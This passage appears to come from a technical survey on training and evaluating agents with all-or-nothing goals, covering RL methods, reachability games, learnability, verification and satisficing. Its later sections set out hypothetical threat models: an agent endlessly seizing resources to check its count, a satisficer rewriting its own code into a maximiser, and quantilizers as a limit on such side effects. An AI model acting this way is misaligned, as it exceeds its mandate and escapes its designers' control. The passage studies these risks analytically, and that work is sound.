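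For example, if the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 2, it must already succeed at least 6.8 per cent of the time without the hint.

This guarantee is weakest for tasks where the model rarely succeeds. The same proof implies that a hint which raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.5 must have a reliance of at least 6.2, the natural logarithm of 500. The guaranteed minimum for the unaided success rate is then at most 0.001, which is no higher than the actual rate. The bound also applies to the model before it trains on the hinted answers, so experiments are needed to show whether the training helps.

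In the paper's experiments, the method modestly improved average accuracy on six maths tests, from 21.9 per cent under plain GRPO to 24.6 per cent for a small Llama model, and from 41.1 to 44.2 per cent for a larger Qwen model. Choosing hints only to produce mixed groups, without penalising reliance on them, gave 23.7 and 42.7 per cent. The full method took 3.8 times as long per training step as GRPO on the Llama model and 2.6 times as long on the Qwen model.

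A curriculum instead changes which problems the model practises on. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) count how many attempts a model needs to solve each problem, stopping at 256. They pick ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256. The model trains on a stronger model's worked solutions to these twenty, then uses GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They run the whole procedure three times, with new measurements each time.

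Across five models and three maths tests, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 23 per cent chance of solving it within 256, so the measure can detect quite rare successes. The result shows that a few examples can make it possible to train on hard problems. But the worked solutions came from a stronger model, so the result doesn't show that reward alone could have done the same.

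Hints and worked solutions require a person or another model that can already solve the problem, and a curriculum requires easier versions of it. Someone with a single-outcome goal may have neither. For example, a chemist might want to make one particular molecule without knowing which simpler molecules would be good practice.

### Learning to reach one state without a reward

Simulated robots can sometimes learn without any of this help. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent one observation of its goal state. The agent received no reward, even for success, and no demonstrations or easier goals. It learned from a contrastive critic, which estimates where each action tends to lead.

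1. The agent tries to reach the goal and stores every state and action along the way.
2. One neural network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ. Another turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, ψ. The critic's score for the pair is φ · ψ, the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. The critic trains on examples from the stored attempts. Each example contains a state and action, a state that did come later in the same attempt, and several states from elsewhere. Training raises the score of the true later state relative to the others.
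4. The score comes to estimate how much more likely the agent is to visit a state after this action than it is in general (on a logarithmic scale). The agent learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal.

Every attempt reaches some state, so the critic can learn from all of them, as in relabelling. Earlier versions of the method had the agent practise on goals of varying difficulty, but Liu and colleagues had it aim for the one hard goal in every attempt. When states are continuous, the agent tries to maximise its probability density at the goal, so it ranks its options as the pointer agent ranks motors, by density. Liu and colleagues used a tolerance to count successes, but not to train the agent.

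The experiments tested the agent on three simulated robot-arm tasks and one maze. They also included an agent that acted at random, to show how hard the tasks were.

| Task | Random attempts, with no successes | Average attempts up to the agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
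| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

Luck can't plausibly explain these successes. If an agent fails 600,000 times in a row, its chance of success is probably below 1 in 200,000 per attempt. The arm learned to move around, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, before it ever completed the task. The agent learned each arm task in all five training runs, sometimes in different ways. In the block task, the agent from one run flicked the block over the wall between the bins, while the agent from another lifted the block and gently dropped it.

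The single goal also worked better than a set of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, rarely reached the goal, even with a hand-designed reward for getting closer. A method that generates its own intermediate goals succeeded only in the maze.

These results are compatible with Verma's 156 wasted steps. GRPO uses only the reward from each attempt, so it treats all failures alike. The contrastive critic also uses the states the agent passed through, which differ between failures.

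### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues had expected the method to explore badly, and they couldn't fully explain why it didn't. When they replaced the two lists of numbers with a single network that scored the state, action and goal together, the agent did much worse, which suggested that the exploration was due to the lists.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose training makes φ for an action equal to the average ψ of the states that follow it. The action's score for the goal is then the average resemblance between those states and the goal, measured as the product of each state's ψ with the goal's ψ. So the agent behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states that resemble the goal, although it receives no such reward.

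Before training, the networks give almost every state a similar list, so almost every state resembles the goal. Training then makes the states the agent has visited resemble the goal less. The critic is trained only to tell states apart, and a component shared by all their lists doesn't help with this. In Bastankhah and colleagues' version, each list is a vector of length 1. If a state's vector has a component of 0.8 in the direction of the goal's vector, the part that can distinguish it from other states has length only 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training reduces the shared component to zero, which leaves the whole length available for telling states apart.

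The agent therefore becomes less likely to return to states it has visited without finding the goal, and it moves on to states that still resemble the goal. Once it reaches the goal, the goal is among the later states of that attempt, so training makes the states along the path resemble the goal more, and the agent starts to repeat the path. Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced this pattern with tables of numbers instead of neural networks, so it doesn't depend on how a network generalises.

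The explanation has some gaps. The theorem about falling resemblance assumes that the goal's vector stays fixed, which is most realistic when the agent is still far from the goal. It also assumes that vectors have length 1, a restriction that Liu and colleagues' original agent did not have. The theorem therefore describes an agent similar, but not identical, to the one that solved the four tasks.

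Bastankhah and colleagues interpret the resemblance as the agent's current belief about where the goal might be. On this reading, the agent still has only one target, and it visits similar states because the target might be there. But when Liu and colleagues gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal, got stuck and left many parts unexplored. So if such an agent fails to reach its goal, that doesn't show the goal is impossible.

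### Valuing only the best attempt

The robot should end up reaching its goal reliably, but someone looking for a faster program or a better mathematical construction needs to find it only once. A thousand failures matter little if the next attempt sets a record, so the average reward is a poor measure of how well the search is going.

One alternative is to value a policy by the expected reward of the best of k attempts. If the reward is all-or-nothing and each attempt succeeds with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success. For a single problem, this ranks policies in the same order as p does, because it rises with p, and the order can change only when rewards have more than two levels.

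With graded rewards, a best-of-k rule can seem to violate the independence axiom. Suppose an agent gets two attempts and must use the same option for both. Option A always scores 1, and option B scores 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The expected best score is 1 for A and 2 × (1 − 0.7²) = 1.02 for B, so B is better. Now suppose each attempt independently has a 50% chance of a fault that reduces its score to 0. The expected best score falls to 0.75 for A and 2 × (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.56, for B, so A is better. This reversal would violate independence if the lotteries were over single attempts. But the agent is choosing between lotteries over pairs of attempts, and independent faults can ruin one attempt in a pair and spare the other. Independence only covers mixing both options with the same lottery, as when a single fault ruins both attempts half the time. In that case the expected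 best scores are 0.5 for A and 0.51 for B, so B is still better. The preferences are coherent once the outcome includes all k attempts.

The entropic objective also favours the best attempts, but it does so through a formula for a single attempt. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model to maximise

log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly high rewards count. Dividing the result by β puts it back on the same scale as the reward. The table shows a policy that scores 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The last three columns give each score's share of the weight in training, which is proportional to exp(βR).

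| β | Value of the policy | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1.31 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 1.78 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 1.95 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

As β grows, the value moves from the average, 1, to the maximum, 2. A policy that always scores 1.5 is better than this one when β is 1 and worse when β is 2.

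For any fixed β, this is ordinary expected utility with utility exp(βR), since taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the options. The agent is risk-seeking but satisfies all four axioms. In the limit of infinite β, only the highest possible reward counts. Any chance of scoring 2, however small, then beats a guaranteed score of 1, so mixture continuity fails just as it does when a hit has infinite value.

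### Training a model on the problem it is trying to solve

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the entropic objective in TTT-Discover, a method they published in January 2026. It trains an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, in eight groups of 64. In each group, the model tries to improve on one earlier solution. The method favours starting points that have led to the best single result, whatever their average result. A run costs about $500.

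The method also adjusts β separately for each starting point. A large β made training unstable early on, and a small β gave too little weight to the tiny improvements possible near the end.

For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without further training. A TTT-Discover run uses the same total number of attempts.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
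|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

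The first three are mathematical problems in which a better construction gives a tighter bound on an unknown constant. TTT-Discover beat repeated sampling on all five problems and set a record on four. It also set records in another programming contest and on a test of methods for cleaning up genetic data. It fell short on the second autocorrelation inequality and did not beat the best human entry on a second chip-programming task.

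These were records in January 2026, but such records may not last long. The bound for the first autocorrelation inequality was 1.50973 until early 2025. AI systems then lowered it to 1.5053, 1.50317 and 1.50314 before TTT-Discover reached 1.50287.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered on the matrix program. By their own timing, the full method produced a program that ran in 1,203 microseconds. Training on the average reward instead of the entropic objective raised this to 1,986. Keeping the entropic objective but starting every attempt from scratch raised it to 5,274, hardly better than the 5,352 from repeated sampling. Building on earlier solutions therefore made the largest difference, and the entropic objective helped a great deal once the model could do that.

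TTT-Discover needs graded rewards. If the reward is all-or-nothing and all 64 attempts in a group score 0, each attempt gets the average weight, so the reward doesn't favour any of them, as in a GRPO group where every answer is wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe sparse and right-or-wrong rewards as the most important direction for future work. For now, the method suits someone who wants the best possible result, and is much less useful to someone who would accept only one particular result.

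### One best answer or several

Once a model finds correct answers, what training should produce depends on how many answers are equally good. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that if exactly one output has the highest reward, only a policy that always produces that output maximizes average reward. For a single-outcome goal, a fully concentrated policy is therefore the only correct result of training.

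If several outputs share the highest reward, any policy that produces only those outputs is optimal. A model that always gives the same correct proof gets the same average reward as one that gives a hundred different correct proofs, so other features of the training process determine which policy the model learns.

In practice, models often concentrate on a few of the correct answers, partly because training can reward only the answers it samples. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group contains both successes and failures but misses a rare kind of correct answer. If half of all attempts are correct and 5 per cent are of the rare kind, this happens in 45 per cent of groups of two, 66 per cent of groups of eight and 19 per cent of groups of 32. Training on such a group can make the common correct answers more likely and the rare kind less likely, because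 the probabilities must add up to 1. Medium-sized groups can therefore reduce variety more than very small ones, which often leave the model unchanged.

Plyusov and colleagues reduce this effect by giving less weight to groups in which most attempts succeed. When trained this way with groups of eight attempts, a Qwen model solved 70.3 per cent of maths problems at least once in 256 attempts, up from 64.1 per cent without the change.

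Another common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model gives three correct outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones with probability 0.25 each. Dymetman shows that as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the original model with its wrong outputs removed. The three correct outputs then have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before.

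A real model may be unable to represent that policy exactly, so it must trade variety against correctness. For example, one imperfect policy for the same five outputs might be correct 93 per cent of the time and keep the three correct outputs in their original proportions. Another might be correct 98 per cent of the time but give a single output 88 per cent of the time. The second policy scores higher if the penalty's weight is below about 0.06. Weakening the penalty therefore favours a concentrated policy whenever it is slightly more accurate.

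Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. When the model chooses the last digit, it can see the middle one but not the first, so it can't reliably produce all nine correct sequences, but it can easily repeat the same digit three times. With a penalty weight of 0.2, 97 per cent of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222, and with a weight of 0.1, 97 per cent were 000.

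A model with access to both earlier digits could represent the ideal policy, but it also collapsed when the penalty was weak. Early in training, concentrating on one answer increased its accuracy fastest. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty made the collapse much less severe. Dymetman presents the argument as a prediction about larger models, not a proof that they must behave this way.

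Under an all-or-nothing goal, a model that always writes 000 has lost nothing, because the other eight correct sequences were worth no more. Someone who objects to the collapse wants variety as well as correctness, and needs to include variety in the goal. But training can still make a model worse when it works on many problems. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes that each had a single correct path, so there was no variety to lose within any maze. They still found that training could reduce the share of mazes the model solved when it had many attempts at each.

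## Deciding when the goal has been satisfied

During training, a program usually judges whether an attempt has succeeded, but an agent working on its own has to decide when to stop. Its goal could count as satisfied when the target has occurred, when the agent has a strategy that reaches the target with probability 1, when it has a series of strategies whose probabilities of success get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, or when it has good evidence that the target occurred.

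### Four senses of "satisfied"

The pointer either stopped at x\* or it didn't, regardless of whether anyone knows. The strongest guarantee an agent can have beforehand is a strategy that succeeds in every possible history. For example, a reliable motor that moves the pointer one centimetre per step will cover the ten centimetres to x\* in ten steps.

*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) covers games in which one player tries to reach a target state while an opponent tries to prevent it, and both move at the same time. Reachability is sure if the player has a strategy that reaches the target in every possible run, and almost-sure if the player has one that reaches it with probability 1. In one game, you throw snowballs at a house with two windows, and in each round your opponent stands behind one of them. If you follow a fixed plan, some sequence of moves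 by your opponent avoids every throw. If you pick a window by tossing a coin each round, you hit with probability 1/2 per round, whatever your opponent does. The chance that you have missed every throw after n rounds is 1/2ⁿ, so you eventually hit with probability 1. Reachability here is almost-sure but not sure, because an endless run of misses is possible but has probability zero.

In another of their games, you hide behind a hill and want to get home. Your opponent has one snowball and can throw it or wait in each round. If you run just as your opponent throws, you get hit and lose. If your opponent throws while you hide, or waits while you run, you get home. Suppose you run with probability p > 0 in each round. A throw catches you running with probability p, so you get home with probability at least 1 − p. Getting home is called limit-sure reachable because you can bring this probability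 as close to 1 as you like, but no strategy achieves 1. A strategy that never runs fails against an opponent who never throws. Any other strategy has a first round in which you might run, and your opponent might throw in that round.

The three grades also differ in how long success takes. De Alfaro and colleagues show that a sure win takes at most as many rounds as there are states. With an almost-sure win, only the average time is bounded, at two rounds for the coin-tossing thrower. With a limit-sure win, even the average can grow without limit. Against an opponent who keeps waiting, a player who runs with probability 0.01 each round takes 100 rounds on average, and one who runs with probability 0.001 takes 1,000.

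An all-or-nothing agent is indifferent between a sure and an almost-sure win, since both have expected utility 1. In the hill game it has no best strategy, though it can get within any margin of 1. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) notes that games with simultaneous moves in general guarantee only strategies that are arbitrarily close to optimal. With no opponent and finitely many states and actions, an agent that can win limit-surely can also win almost surely. The agent with ever more reliable latches can win only limit-surely, because it has infinitely many latches to choose from.

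Whether the goal has been satisfied is separate from whether there is evidence that it has. A broken gauge can read 40.00 when the pointer is at the left end, and the pointer can stop at x\* when no one can see it. An all-or-nothing agent values hitting x\* itself, so evidence matters to it only for deciding what to do next.

### Reaching, being there on time and staying

The goal "the pointer is at x\*" also doesn't specify a time. Suppose a motor moves the pointer every second to one of the 101 whole-centimetre marks, chosen at random. The probability that the pointer is at x\* is 1 for at least one second, 1/101 at noon, and 0 for every second for ever.

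Suppose a history records only the pointer's position at each second. Then exactly one infinite history satisfies "always at x\*", the one in which every entry is x\*, so this is a single-outcome goal in the strictest sense, even on a rail with only 101 marks. Infinitely many histories satisfy "at x\* at noon", since the pointer can be anywhere at other times. If a peg holds the pointer at x\* from the start, the one history that satisfies "always at x\*" has probability 1.

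Staying for ever requires unusual reliability. If a clamp slips with probability 0.001 each second, it holds for an hour only 2.7 per cent of the time, and it holds for ever with probability zero. The clamp has a chance of holding for ever only if the risk of slipping shrinks fast enough. If that risk is 0.001 in the first hour and halves every hour after that, the risks add up to 0.002, so the clamp holds for ever with probability at least 0.998. In an earlier version of their paper, de Alfaro and colleagues report that the three grades of winning coincide for goals of this kind. In their finite games, a player who can make the chance of always staying as close to 1 as desired also has a strategy that is sure to stay.

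Computer scientists write such goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for conditions on infinite histories. Its operators include F for "eventually" and G for "always". The goals differ in what an observer can establish from a finite record of the history.

| Goal | In LTL | Can a finite record confirm success? | Can it confirm failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At x\* at some time | F x\* | Yes | No |
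| At x\* at every time | G x\* | No | Yes |
| At x\* from some time on | F G x\* | No | No |
| At x\* at step 10 | Ten steps of "next" | Yes | Yes |

The answers assume the agent can see which mark the pointer is on. Even then, only the goal with a fixed date is certain to be settled as satisfied or not satisfied.

### Why some goals can't be learned with a guarantee

The same distinction determines whether a learning agent can be confident in its policy after a finite amount of practice. The usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses a margin and a permitted failure rate δ, and the agent must find a policy within that margin of the best possible one with probability at least 1 − δ. The amount of practice it needs may depend on the margin, δ, and the number of states and actions, but not on unknown facts about how the world behaves.

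*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL goal meets this standard only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it has been satisfied. Of the four goals in the table, only "at x\* at step 10" qualifies.

The proof uses two worlds that look alike. In the pointer version, the agent has a red button and a green button. In the first world, each press of the red button sends the pointer to x\* for good with probability p, and each press of the green button sends it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second world, the buttons' effects are swapped. The agent wants the pointer to reach x\* eventually, and during practice it can reset the pointer and start again.

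Pressing the right button forever succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, and pressing the wrong one never succeeds. But until the pointer moves, the agent can't tell which world it's in.

1. The probability that N practice presses produce no movement is (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. In that case, the agent has seen the same thing in both worlds. No policy is close to the best in both, since even pressing the buttons at random succeeds only half the time. In at least one world, the agent therefore chooses badly at least half the time.
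3. Its failure rate in that world is at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. Keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 5 per cent, the agent needs at least 22 presses if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of presses is enough to guarantee success. The goal "never enter the dead end" fails in the same two worlds for the same reason. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms in such worlds, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that as p fell, the algorithms needed more and more practice to have a 90 per cent chance of a good policy.

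An agent can still learn to reach x\*. In a world where p is 0.1, it will soon find the right button. But it has no point at which it can stop practising and be confident, in every possible world, that its policy is good.

### Repairing the goal with a deadline or a discount

Suppose the pointer has to reach x\* within 100 presses. The right button now succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If p is below about 0.0005, that is less than 5 per cent, so choosing the wrong button lowers the chance of success by less than 0.05. If p is larger, about 4,500 practice presses are enough to reduce the failure rate to 5 per cent. The agent can therefore practise 4,500 times, guess if nothing has moved, and meet a margin of 0.05 and a failure rate of 5 per cent whatever p is.

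Discounting has a similar effect. If reaching x\* at step t is worth 0.98ᵗ, the right button is worth 0.33 when p is 0.01 but only 0.005 when p is 0.0001. Again, the choice hardly matters in worlds that are hard to tell apart. Without a deadline or a discount, the right button is worth 1 in all these worlds.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove a more general result in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, which is that every uniformly continuous goal is learnable to the PAC standard. A goal is uniformly continuous if, for every margin, there is some number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for their first H steps differ in value by no more than the margin. To prove the result, they cut each history off at step H, assign it the value of one chosen continuation, and then apply a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length.

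With the discount above, H = 149 is enough for a margin of 0.05, because reaching x\* after that is worth less than 0.05. No H is enough for an undiscounted "eventually at x\*", because two histories can agree for any number of steps and then differ in value by 1 if the pointer reaches x\* in only one of them.

This continuity differs from the weak continuity of preferences that the pointer agent violates. The goal "at mark 40 at step 10" has utility 1 if it is met and 0 otherwise, even if the pointer stops at mark 41. Yet the goal is uniformly continuous in Yang and colleagues' sense, because any two histories that agree for ten steps have the same value. An all-or-nothing goal can therefore be learnable if it specifies a fixed time. However, the theorem assumes finitely many states, so it doesn't cover an agent that must hit an exact point on a continuous rail.

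The guarantee can also be impractical. The general proof treats every possible history up to step H as a separate state. With 101 marks and three actions, there are about 6 × 10²⁴ histories of ten steps. For the goal "at mark 40 at step 10", the agent needs to track only the pointer's position and the time, about a thousand combinations. A goal can also be learnable without being continuous. Yang and colleagues construct one, though they know of no similar goal in earlier work.

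Another repair is to learn more about the world. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.001, the formula gives a definite amount of practice. But *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) points out that facts such as the smallest transition probability and the expected distance to the target are typically unknown. It therefore aims for a policy that becomes optimal in the long run, with no guarantee of when. Changing the goal also has a drawback. Versions of temporal logic limited to finite histories can express a great deal, but not conditions on an infinite history (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, 2026). Someone who wants the pointer to stay at x\* forever has to accept a substitute, such as staying there for a year.

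### What a measurement can confirm

So far we have assumed that the agent can see where the pointer is. On a continuous rail, no gauge can prove an exact hit, but a good reading can still be strong evidence of one. The strength of that evidence depends on how the pointer got there.

Suppose a latch catches the pointer at x\* one time in five, and otherwise the pointer stops anywhere with equal probability. A gauge accurate to the nearest tenth of a millimetre reads 40.00. A miss would produce that reading only one time in 10,000, so the probability of an exact hit is now

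0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0001) = 0.9996.

One more correct digit would reduce the remaining doubt from 0.0004 to 0.00004, but no finite number of digits would remove it.

If there is no latch and the motor scatters the pointer smoothly, the probability of an exact hit is zero both before and after the reading. An agent that sees 40.000000 on the gauge should conclude that it has almost certainly missed by a tiny distance. The reading is evidence of an exact hit only if some mechanism gave x\* a positive probability beforehand. With a tolerance of one centimetre, the problem mostly disappears, because a reading of 40.30 leaves no doubt that the goal was met unless the gauge is faulty.

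### When a nearly certain agent stops checking

Gauges and memories can be faulty, though. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this could keep an AI system busy indefinitely even if its goal seemed modest. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it always values becoming more certain that there are ten over stopping. Bostrom feared that such an agent would turn more and more of the world into equipment for checking the count.

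However, an all-or-nothing agent doesn't value certainty in itself, so checking is useful only if it might reveal a miss that the agent can still correct. If the goal was "at x\* at noon" and noon has passed, nothing the agent learns can change the result, so it is indifferent between checking and stopping. A deadline therefore removes the reason to check afterwards, but not beforehand. A goal to be achieved "as soon as possible" has no such cutoff, because late success still has some value.

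Suppose there is no deadline and the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the pointer is at x\*. If the pointer is not there, each check has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the miss, which the agent can then correct. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.0005, the second by 0.00025 and so on. If checks have no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop. But all the checks together can't raise the chance of success by more than 0.001, because that was the chance of a miss at the start.

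Even a small cost therefore ends the process. If a check costs c, measured as a fraction of the value of a hit, the nth check is worth making only if

0.001/2ⁿ > c.

Suppose each check costs $1 and halves the agent's remaining doubt about whether it has scored a hit. An agent that values a hit at $1 million makes nine checks, and one that values it at $1 trillion makes 29. Because each check halves the doubt, making the hit a million times more valuable adds only 20 checks.

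The result is less reassuring if checks become more expensive as doubt shrinks. Suppose the first check costs $1 and each later one costs ten times as much as the last. The trillion-dollar agent makes only seven checks, but they cost it $1.1 million in total. In principle, it would pay up to $1 billion to remove the last 0.1 per cent of doubt. An agent that values a hit above every amount of money would pay any price to reduce its doubt further.

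A purely all-or-nothing agent doesn't care about money, so it cares about a cost only if the cost lowers the chance of a hit. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the apparatus beyond repair, this agent also stops after nine checks. Large projects to remove tiny doubts would plausibly carry similar risks, but a designer can't count on that, since a capable agent would look for safer ways to check.

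### Settling for good enough

Another approach is to build an agent that accepts a good enough option instead of insisting on the best one. This is called satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people often choose this way, accepting an option that meets their aspiration level. What the level applies to matters a great deal.

*Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (2026) gives an option utility 1 if its quality reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the option's value is the probability that it reaches the threshold. This goal is all-or-nothing, but many outcomes satisfy it. An agent that maximises this probability can accept modest quality, but it still gains from every free check that the option meets the threshold.

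A satisficer with a high enough threshold chooses the same option as an optimiser. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) considers an agent choosing among options with unknown average rewards and sets the threshold halfway between the best average and the second best, so only the best option meets it. If the threshold applies to outcomes, satisficing and optimising are always the same for the pointer agent, because its utility takes only two values and only x\* meets a threshold between them.

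For an agent to stop before it is certain of success, its threshold for an acceptable option has to apply to the probability of success. An agent that accepts any option with at least a 99 per cent chance of success can stop when it is 99.9 per cent sure, even if further checks would take no time or resources. It no longer ranks options by expected utility, because it treats 99 and 99.9 per cent as equally acceptable.

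Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), argues that this kind of agent may turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose an agent is satisfied once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine. It could meet that target by becoming a maximiser, which will do at least as well by the same measure. If working out a good plan is hard and rewriting its own code is easy, the rewrite may be the simplest acceptable option.

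A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expected total is only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse them and get ten, for an expected total of nine. She therefore meets her target by rewriting herself as a maximiser before the toss.

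Sally could also meet it by choosing a whole plan in advance and sticking to it, without rewriting herself. When an agent already has an acceptable option, becoming a maximiser is just another. In the discussion, Armstrong agrees that a satisficer is indifferent among the options that pass. So the argument shows only that satisficing permits the change, although the title suggests that a satisficer generally wants it. This is still a serious weakness, because some acceptable options could be dangerous and the rule gives no way to choose among them.

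Other commenters objected that a satisficer should cap the value of each outcome instead of the average. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of ten, which satisfies Armstrong's agent, but the gamble is worth almost nothing if no outcome can count for more than nine. An agent with capped values is still an ordinary expected utility maximiser, though, so it has the same reason as Bostrom's agent to keep checking.

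### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer specifies how to choose among good options. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises the proposal in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a base distribution over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

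This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If q is 0.1, the expected harm from any side effect is at most ten times what it would be if the agent copied the base distribution. Suppose one person in 1,000 would respond to a tiny doubt by building a factory full of gauges. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, even if the factory has the highest expected utility. MIRI suggests that it may also avoid building a maximiser, since that would be a bizarre thing for a person to do. *When to use quantilization* gives the reasoning for trusting the base distribution: a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves.

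A quantilizer's limit on harm also limits its chance of hitting a very small target. If sampling from the base distribution hits x\* with probability 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 hits it with probability at most 0.01. To make success likely, the designer would have to reduce q to about 0.001, which allows side effects to become 1,000 times as harmful. If the base distribution has no chance of hitting x\* exactly, neither does the quantilizer, however small q is. The method works best when ordinary behaviour already includes a good solution, such as sliding the pointer against a peg.

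MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when making repeated decisions. The factor of 1/q can apply to each decision, so after ten separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes over whole plans, including how many times to check, keeps the factor at ten, but it needs a base distribution over whole plans.

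## Choosing between a single-outcome goal and a goal that grows with quantity

A designer worried about an agent built to make as many paperclips as possible might ask for just one instead. This replaces a quantity goal, whose value rises with the amount of something, with a goal that a single success can satisfy. Whether the new agent behaves more modestly depends on what "just one" means and what else its utility function rewards.

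### Three choices for four agents

Suppose four agents care only about n, the number of paperclips that exist at the end. The quantity agent has utility n. The square-root agent has utility √n, which is concave, meaning each extra paperclip adds less than the one before. The at-least-one agent has utility 1 if there are any paperclips and 0 otherwise. The exactly-one agent has utility 1 if n is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it has a single-outcome goal.

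| Choice | Quantity | Square root | At least one | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for certain, or a 50% chance of ten and otherwise none | Gambles (5 against 1) | Gambles (1.58 against 1) | Takes the one (1 against 0.5) | Takes the one (1 against 0) |
| A free second paperclip | Accepts (+1) | Accepts (+0.41) | Indifferent (0) | Refuses (−1) |
| Spare resources that raise the chance of making one from 0.99 to 0.991 | Uses them (+0.001) | Uses them (+0.001) | Uses them (+0.001) | Uses them (+0.001) |

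A more sharply curved function would change the square-root agent's first answer. With utility n/(n + 1), the certain paperclip is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.45, so the agent takes the certain one. This function never exceeds 1, but it rises with every additional paperclip, so an agent with a bounded utility function may still always gain from having more. Only the at-least-one and exactly-one agents saturate, which means they reach a point where nothing can raise their utility further.

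All four agents use the spare resources, because for each of them one paperclip is worth 1 more than none. If the same resources could make a second paperclip, the quantity agent would make it instead and gain 1 rather than 0.001.

The at-least-one agent might make a second paperclip too, because it is indifferent to a second only when it is sure of the first. If each attempt works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a second attempt raises its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.9999, and a third raises it to 0.999999. With free wire it would keep going, and an observer would find it hard to distinguish from the quantity agent. For the exactly-one agent, a second attempt would cut the chance of success from 0.99 to about 0.02, so it would use the wire to build gauges and guards for the first paperclip.

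### What it takes to buy an agent off

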